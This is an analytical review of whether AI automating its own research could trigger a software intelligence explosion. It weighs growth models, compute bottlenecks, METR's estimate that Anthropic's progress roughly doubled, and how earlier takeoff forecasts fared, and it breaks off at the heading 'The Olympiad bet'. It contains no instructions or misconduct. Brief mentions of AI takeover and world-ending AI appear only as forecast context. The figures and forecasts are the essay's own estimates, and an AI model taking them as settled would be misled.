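In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold at r = 1 with a hypothetical AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress keeps slowing. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

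Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by Epoch AI that compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate for language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
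| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 (range 1.1 to 3.2) |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought the true value could be up to twice as high because some kinds of improvement multiply each other, and perhaps twice as high again because AI also becomes able to do new things. Their best guess was a range of 1 to 4, which they then halved to between 0.5 and 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments. Each adjustment is a guess at a factor of about two, which is enough to move r from 0.7 to 1.4. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%.

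The estimate of r also depends on whether computing power for experiments counts as research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives r = 1.07. Including computing power raises input growth to about 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8. So even if the efficiency figure is right, this record does not show whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

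The efficiency figure is the more uncertain of the two. Tadepalli combined four estimates, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth is 0.09, because it includes only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. On its own, it would make r about 0.1, and progress on fixed hardware would fizzle out almost immediately. That is probably too pessimistic, since an invention as good as the transformer would still bring a large gain on an already large stock of hardware. But if past gains mostly came from using the same inventions at larger scale, they are a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve without more chips.

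The ratio can also mislead while input growth is changing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that it equals r only when progress is growing at a steady rate. In the worked example, a small change in input growth would take about 15 months to have half its eventual effect on progress. Recent changes have been large. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate of r from such a period could be too low if it counts the AI's work as input, because the benefits have not arrived yet. If it counts only people, the estimate is too high because the AI's work is attributed to them.

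Hardware would not stay fixed, because AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. The r values of these loops add together. Forethought gives about a 65% chance that automated chip design alone would produce accelerating progress, 80% for automated chip production, and 90% for all three loops together, including software. But new chips take many months to reach data centres and new factories take years to build, so a takeoff that lasts a year or less would have to come mostly from software.

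### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI systems doing research need computing power to test ideas as well as to think of them. Software improved while the supply of chips was growing quickly, and larger experiments may have caused much of that improvement. If the supply of hardware were fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

Forethought offers several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate from them, and a large AI workforce could catch bugs beforehand, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one once its result is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools around a model, need few large experiments.

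Whether these replies are enough depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per researcher. Its value changes the condition for a runaway acceleration:

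| Elasticity | Condition for runaway acceleration on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1, as in the basic model |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing power in research; r above 2 if γ is one half |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, thinking replaces computing power easily. But the companies' best models also grew, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero,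 the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If progress depends on full-scale experiments, the argument that better software reduces the computing power experiments need largely fails. Better software also makes the leading models more capable for the same computing power, so the standard for a full-scale experiment rises at the same rate. Extrapolation from small experiments looks more promising. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. However, a fixed advantage like this raises the limit only once. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments for progress to keep accelerating, and nobody knows whether they would.

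Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training. Their estimates would still hold if the true proportion was different but constant. But if it changed over the decade, the result for full-scale experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of such experiments constant.

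An elasticity below 1 limits how much AI labour can raise the research input, but the limit may be high. If labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited AI labour can at most double the research input with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.8, it could raise the input up to 16-fold, which would make progress about seven times as fast if λ is 0.7. Scarce computing power could therefore prevent a runaway acceleration and still leave room for a fast takeoff.

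### Tasks that resist automation

Research consists of many different tasks, and AI may do some of them badly for a long time. The basic model leaves this problem out because it treats the number of researchers as a substitute for their quality. As Tadepalli points out, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

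Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks. Progress accelerates without limit only if both increase fast enough. If AI takes on new tasks too slowly, the work left to people limits overall progress even as AI gets more efficient. If AI takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more and more of them.

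Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. For efficiency it is the 1.07 mentioned above, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For the spread to new tasks it is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges:

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only the spread to new tasks | 37% |
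| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% reflects ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, much of which is weak, and he stresses that it is not the probability of a runaway acceleration. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated without limit, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

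To estimate how quickly AI takes on new tasks, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The figure depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and it assumes that length alone makes a task hard for AI. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that other things matter too, so the condition may be harder to meet than the 3.45 implies. Yet uncertainty about how fast time horizons grow explained almost none of the variation in whether progress took off. In this model, a steeper METR curve is weak evidence for a runaway acceleration, because efficiency is usually the limiting factor.

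How much the remaining human tasks hold back research depends on how well more work on other tasks can substitute for them. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, automating half of them can at most double research output, even with unlimited AI labour, and automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli used, the limits are about sixfold and 370-fold.

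The lower limits fit both a gradual takeoff and the abrupt form of the research-feedback scenario, so little acceleration at 50% automation would not tell the two apart, even though the limits are often given as a reason to expect a gradual takeoff. Tadepalli's model cannot describe the final step to full automation, because it assumes that people always keep some share of the work. It also leaves out computing power for experiments, and it treats research judgement better than any human's as just another gain in efficiency.

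*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test for the period before full automation, based on how much a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases research productivity. By rough estimates, an increase of 15% would let the acceleration sustain itself, and the actual increase since the launch of coding agents was about 9%, judging by reported gains among engineers. Feedback of that strength would fade without growth in human effort and computing power. If it stayed constant while those inputs kept growing, progress would eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as without the feedback. The 9% figure had also been rising, so being below the threshold in 2026 is weak evidence about the following years.

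Acceleration may also come in spurts. If training a model consists of two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Progress could be very fast until that step used almost no computing power, then stall until AI could improve the other. A short burst of acceleration is therefore weak evidence that lasting acceleration has begun.

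### The time each cycle takes

In the basic model, every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, many improvements have to wait until a new AI model is trained, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

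If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite, however fast it grows. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles get shorter and shorter. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years. The faster AI then needs one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

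A three-month cycle changes the worked example a great deal. The table below keeps the fivefold initial speed-up, but the AI researchers benefit from their own discoveries only when a new model arrives at the end of each cycle.

| Months after automation | r = 1.4, no delay | r = 1.4, three-month cycles | r = 0.7, three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 | 54-fold | 10-fold | 7-fold |
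| 9 | 6,100-fold | 42-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 | infinite before this date | 250-fold | 35-fold |

With the delay, the gain in the first year is 250-fold instead of infinite, which is still about five years of progress at the old pace. The delay also makes the two values of r give identical results for the first three months and results that differ by less than a factor of 1.5 after six months. By the time observers could use noisy measurements to tell the two values apart, a fast takeoff might be well under way.

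Training need not always take three months. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. Repeating this would make each cycle shorter than the last. Ord doubts that the cycles could shrink towards zero, because each kind of improvement probably has some minimum duration. Changes to the tools around a model, for example, take seconds to test, but they probably soon stop helping if the model stays the same.

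He therefore expects growth to be exponential at first, then faster than exponential while AI shortens the cycles, then exponential again at a much higher rate once the cycles can get no shorter. He expects it to level off eventually. Such growth could still be fast and dangerous. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Even without delays, growth can also be faster than exponential and never reach infinity. If A grows in proportion to A × log(A), for instance because each AI researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues, the growth rate keeps rising but A is finite at every date. The basic model allows only powers of A, so any lasting growth faster than exponential in that model reaches infinity within a finite time.

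Measurements over a limited period cannot settle which kind of growth is under way. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would look like a path to infinity under the basic model, but the same pattern could continue for ever without reaching it. A measured r above 1 is evidence for runaway acceleration and an r below 1 is evidence against it, but r could change as AI improves. It would also be valuable to know how long the cycles take and how much shorter they can get. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report the length of their cycles.

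## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The formal models leave open how strongly AI's own work feeds back into AI progress. Before 2026, AI did too little of the research to measure this well. Measurements since then bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up is growing, and that the process would sustain itself with fixed computing power. A runaway takeoff from software alone requires all three, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

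### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how Anthropic does its research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

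The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
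| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made progress in one year that would previously have taken nearly two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the scores. Other analyses gave results from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old pace.

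METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, exaggerating the company's acceleration, which would favour the lower estimate. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making their scores a poorer guide to real progress, which would favour the higher estimate.

METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It dated each model by the day most employees could use it, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and worked from records without trying the unreleased models itself. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models fill in the points around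 that jump, and that the data then no longer fit this account. Including them also raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old one.

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already sped up in 2024, when AI could do little research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for the rapid gains of early 2026, including chance, more training computation, general improvement in models' ability to work as agents, and feedback from AI research. A full year of faster progress makes chance less likely, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Better training methods remain a possible explanation, and people might have found them without much help from AI.

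METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The extra progress is 0.9 times the old pace, so AI would account for about 0.7 times the old pace. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The measured speed-up therefore comes mostly from people and AI working together.

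### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying competitors could use it to speed up their own work. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that they also include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the index figures but must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

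Some facts support giving weight to METR's judgement. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether it gets access in future.

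Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, although its public wording made them seem lower. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible, though the company thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private version.

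The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. The threshold is met only when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

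### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that AI must be giving researchers a roughly tenfold uplift if it has doubled the overall pace.

In Cotra's calculation, effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training computation is growing no faster than before, software has to account for all of the acceleration. If each source used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four while training computation still contributes one requires three units from software, which then has to improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it. The calculation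 assumes that equal gains on the index correspond to equal multiples of effective compute.

Software progress in turn depends on research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight:

software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

If experiment compute follows its old trend, doubling software progress requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times, which gives the range of 4 to 9. This range depends on the equal weights and on the assumption that AI did not lead Anthropic to use more computing power for experiments.

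Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months the uplift may need to be about ten. The size of this correction is a guess. If ideas get harder to find at the rate used earlier to illustrate the growth model (β = 0.5), one extra doubling of software efficiency would double the labour required and raise the required uplift from 4–9 to 8–18.

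A tenfold uplift is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the same idea to a company's claim of fourfold uplift. If the claim is true, the company should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who do everything four times as fast without it, including thinking and holding meetings. The analysis, published in April 2026, describes a fourfold uplift at Anthropic as very unlikely at that time.

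Anthropic employees informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, close to Cotra's figure. That agreement is weak support, because people find it hard to judge how much they would have done without AI. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but a threefold gain in speed. The difference may arise because they finish many more tasks that are not worth much or that they would otherwise have skipped. METR staff gave lower answers than others, which was one reason METR doubted the size of the reported gains.

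Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone bring an uplift of more than two if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He guessed that overall progress doubles at an uplift of about 3.5, compared with Cotra's figure of ten. The uplift inferred from a given acceleration therefore depends heavily on the model of research.

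A higher uplift is also mixed evidence for a runaway takeoff. If AI has already multiplied research labour by ten and overall progress has only doubled, other limits are holding back much of the gain from the extra labour. In Cotra's formula, multiplying labour by another ten without more experiment compute would make software progress only about 3.2 times as fast. Her inference therefore suggests both very capable AI and a substantial bottleneck.

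### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but companies also need computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI gave Anthropic a strong reason to use more computing power for such tests. If each researcher can prepare four times as many experiments, the company will want to run more of them.

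Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI quadruples labour and the company responds by quadrupling research compute, the extra labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast and the extra compute makes it another 1.9 times as fast, so the pace quadruples overall. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%.

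Applying the same division to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the acceleration and research compute 36%, with 20% left for other causes. This is how Tadepalli gets AI's share below half. His argument also affects Cotra's inference, which holds experiment compute to its old trend:

| Assumption | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, experiment compute on its old trend | 4 times | 9 times |
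| Labour weight of 0.55, experiment compute on its old trend | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Experiment compute rises in proportion to labour | 2 times | 3 times |

If computing power kept up with labour, a twofold or threefold uplift would have been enough before ideas became harder to find. So if Tadepalli is right about how the company responded, the tenfold estimate is too high.

Interviews with Anthropic staff give his account some support. One researcher described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked, and another said that the limits were now ideas and computing power, no longer writing code. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats these remarks and describes the conditions under which his result would fail. AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with each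 doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of its optimal adjustment.

These conditions are not absurd, since Anthropic seems to have been short of computing power. Tadepalli thinks leading companies allocate computing power too carefully for such a slow adjustment to be plausible. But he infers the growth in Anthropic's computing power for research from the company's incentives, because Anthropic has not published the figures that would show it.

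More is known about total spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Steady growth helps explain why progress was fast, but not why it sped up. Compute could explain the speedup only if research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before, which could have happened if Anthropic gave research a larger share of the total.

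The dispute is partly about how to assign credit. Without AI, Anthropic might not have had the extra experiments to run or a reason to buy computing power for them. If so, AI caused both gains, and METR could reasonably have counted them together. Tadepalli's division is more useful for assessing a takeoff on fixed hardware because it separates out the gain that requires more chips.

The claim that AI speeds up research still holds despite the objection. Even with the estimate of 1.4 for all developers and a 44% share for AI, AI alone would have made progress about 18% faster. The speedup is close to zero only at the bottom of METR's range. The headline figure of two makes the size of the speedup look much more certain than it is.

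### Signs that the speed-up is growing

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research, even when the work would take a skilled person several days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

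OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives more detailed figures. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights the uneven results, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

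It is hard to infer from the doubling how much faster research has become, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Even if the 46% applied to all research work, AI did its part instantly, and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would be at most 1.85 times as fast.

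Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. The share cannot rise 26-fold again, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over. Still, the increase is large, and this share is a closer measure of AI research automation than the amount of code that people and AI write together.

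A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of the problems with company data. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

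Random assignment makes it less likely that the Fable 5 group did better only because it had stronger researchers or easier work. The two models came out about four months apart, so the result is direct evidence that newer AI can help more with the same task. But the study was a pilot with only one task, and its outcome, how fast a script runs, is something a computer can measure. We can't tell from the result how much either model helped compared with no AI, or whether they would differ as much on research that depends on judgement.

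All these measures suggest that the speed-up is growing, but they mostly cover what AI can do or how much people use it. METR's estimate of overall progress gives only an average pace for the year since October 2025, and different paths could produce that average. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 times its old level at the start and stayed there, or risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 times over the year. Halfway through, the two paths would differ by less than three months of progress at the old pace, which is hard to detect with a few models and noisy scores. The evidence that the speed-up is growing is therefore good for the work AI can do, but weaker for overall progress.

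### Whether the loop could sustain itself

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI developers have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress, that ideas get harder to find, and that real research is harder than benchmark tasks. Better AI may then be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

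In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Naam wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's result weakens any argument that progress had not accelerated at all, but a doubled pace is still far from a self-sustaining loop.

A rough calculation shows how far AI is from sustaining the current pace alone. Suppose the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9. If AI's share of the increase is 80%, METR's figure, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38% of current progress. The other 62% comes from growth in human effort and computing power and from other causes. To maintain the current pace without them, AI would have to contribute about 2.6 times as much. With Tadepalli's share of 44%, AI accounts for only 21% of current progress and would have to contribute 4.8 times as much, which is close to the low end of Naam's range.

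*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a smaller shortfall. It estimates that a one-point rise on the index raised research productivity by 9%, but 15% is needed, so the loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong. All of these figures put the loop below the threshold in 2026, but they are too imprecise to show how long it will stay there. A shortfall of two or three times could disappear within a year or so if uplift grows as quickly as the task measures suggest, or last much longer if growing difficulty cancels the gains.

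Anthropic's spending on computing power was also growing fast when these observations were made. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. This finding doesn't establish what would happen on fixed hardware, because Anthropic expects to have much more hardware a year from now. Tadepalli thinks METR expected no shortage of experiment compute precisely because Anthropic can buy more.

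AI systems that do research also need computing power to run. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and TechRadar reported that some used up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, comparable to the cost of another skilled employee. If the supply of chips were fixed, each additional AI system doing research would leave less computing power for experiments unless the software became more efficient.

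*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree too much about these bottlenecks for argument alone to settle the matter. A direct test would give research teams better AI while holding their total computing power fixed, then measure whether their software progress kept accelerating over several rounds of improvement. Faster work in the first round alone would not be enough evidence, since it could happen even with r below 1. No company has published such a test, so the record neither supports nor refutes the claim that the loop could sustain itself with fixed computing power.

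### What changed after October 2025

A change in the rate of progress can look like a jump if observers check only occasionally. If someone extended Anthropic's old trend to October 2026 without looking at anything released during the year, they would find the company's actual level about eleven months ahead of the prediction. By AI Impacts' method for older technologies, this would look like an eleven-month discontinuity. But at 1.9 times the old pace, the lead grows by about 0.9 months every month, and the unreleased models fit that gradual growth better than a single jump.

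The steeper slope is therefore continuous, but it could still lead to a fast takeoff. If the pace doubled every year, three years at 2, 4 and 8 times the old pace would bring as much progress as fourteen years at the old pace, without a jump. METR's assessment gives little support to the threshold-jump scenario, but it shows the kind of acceleration expected from the gradual form of research feedback.

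Until about October 2025, progress came overwhelmingly from people and the computing power they used. After that, if METR is right, a substantial and probably rising part came from AI. The date is approximate because people already used coding agents earlier in 2025, and other causes contributed to the first months of faster progress. Anyone who extends the recent slope is now assuming something about future AI assistance as well as future spending and human effort, while anyone who extends the slope from before October 2025 is assuming that the assistance will disappear.

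The recent record can test the research-feedback scenario in a way that decades of human-driven progress could not. In an extreme version of the abrupt form, progress does not noticeably accelerate until AI does nearly all the research. The evidence from Anthropic counts against that version, because progress appears to have accelerated while people still controlled the most important work. It does not count against a version in which AI first speeds up progress moderately, then far more once it takes over the last human tasks.

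## Forecasts made in advance and how they have been revised

After seeing a moderate acceleration, people can reconcile it with almost any view of takeoff. Forecasts they wrote down beforehand are harder to adjust, and participants in the takeoff debate have recorded enough of them since 2008 to compare with what happened. Most of these forecasts concern side issues, because the two camps disagree mainly about the last months before superhuman AI.

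### The 2008 debate

The central question between Yudkowsky and Hanson, whether a single AI would race ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, is still open. Events have largely settled several of their other disagreements. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) identifies these and assesses who came closer.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
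| Would AI come before computer emulations of human brains? | Yes | Emulations slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs became standardised | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

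The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, and says that other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

The score of three to two is less informative than it looks, because two of the five questions, on Cyc and brain emulation, have little to do with the speed of a takeoff. The other three matter because a lone project can get far ahead more easily if rivals cannot use its discoveries and if it needs little hardware. But the two questions about sharing both depended on whether AI designs would converge. Designs did converge, on neural networks and mostly on transformers, but we should count that only once. The remaining evidence counts against the sudden-insight scenario and overlaps heavily with the history of AI inventions.

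Other predictions were too vague to score. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI could do without most accumulated human knowledge, and Hanson thought that knowledge was essential. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games, which Yudkowsky counted in his favor. Language models, however, learn from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky later said that the generality of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with a simple design, had confirmed his side of the debate. The reviewer searched the transcript and found no clear prediction of this.

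One reader of the review suggested that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still argue about how it turned out. Another thought the review misread the evidence in several places, but gave no examples. These objections are good reasons not to trust the exact score, but they do little to defend Yudkowsky's position on computing power, where the result is clearest.

Hanson's success on side issues does not make him right about takeoff either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with one invention leading to another over decades or centuries. AI time horizons have been doubling every few months, which fits that forecast badly.

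### The 2021 exchange

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to commit to predictions about the near future. Yudkowsky was reluctant, because his confident claims were about what happens after AI passes some critical point. Their conversation still contains several forecasts that we can now check.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Poor at first, then steadily better | Neither stagnation nor a massive leap would be very surprising | Steadily better, but faster than Christiano guessed |
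| Investment in AI | Rises into the trillions of dollars | Rises quickly only if AI earns huge profits that regulators cannot block | $895 billion of commitments at Anthropic alone |
| Yearly revenue before superhuman AI | Probably trillions of dollars | Need not reach a trillion | About $108 billion at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | Shares do worse than those of other AI companies | No forecast | Became one of the world's most valuable companies |
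| AI's effect on AI research | Doubles the overall pace before any takeover | Doubted that anyone could measure the pace | Roughly doubled pace at Anthropic, mostly because of AI, by METR's estimate |

Christiano did better on the general direction but was often wrong about the details. OpenAI had just released Codex, an early coding model, and he guessed that its value would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. After four doublings, it would still be less than $160 million a year in 2025. In September of that year, Anthropic's Claude Code alone had sales running at over $500 million a year, according to a figure quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

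Yudkowsky considered betting on "literally anything else" but Christiano's curve, and he would probably have won. But he had ruled out almost nothing himself, so he would have won only because Christiano's forecast was precise enough to be wrong.

The revenue forecasts remain unresolved. Yudkowsky's view allowed for a world-ending AI to arrive before any earlier AI had earned a trillion dollars, and revenue is still far below that. He mentioned AI companions as a possible hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years. He also said that any big jump in a product's revenue would probably come in a lightly regulated field such as coding.

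The forecast about research is the most relevant to takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a point at which people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as before. Christiano insisted on measuring progress by overall output, taking every real bottleneck into account. The next doubling of the pace might then take six months, and the one after that three months. Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could measure progress in AI, and said that AI doing all the AI research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world.

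If METR is right about Anthropic, the company has come close to Christiano's first doubling while people still direct the work. His forecast has not yet fully come true, because he meant the whole field and METR's figure for all developers was only 1.4. The forecast is also not very reassuring, because in his sequence the later doublings follow within months.

### The Olympiad bet

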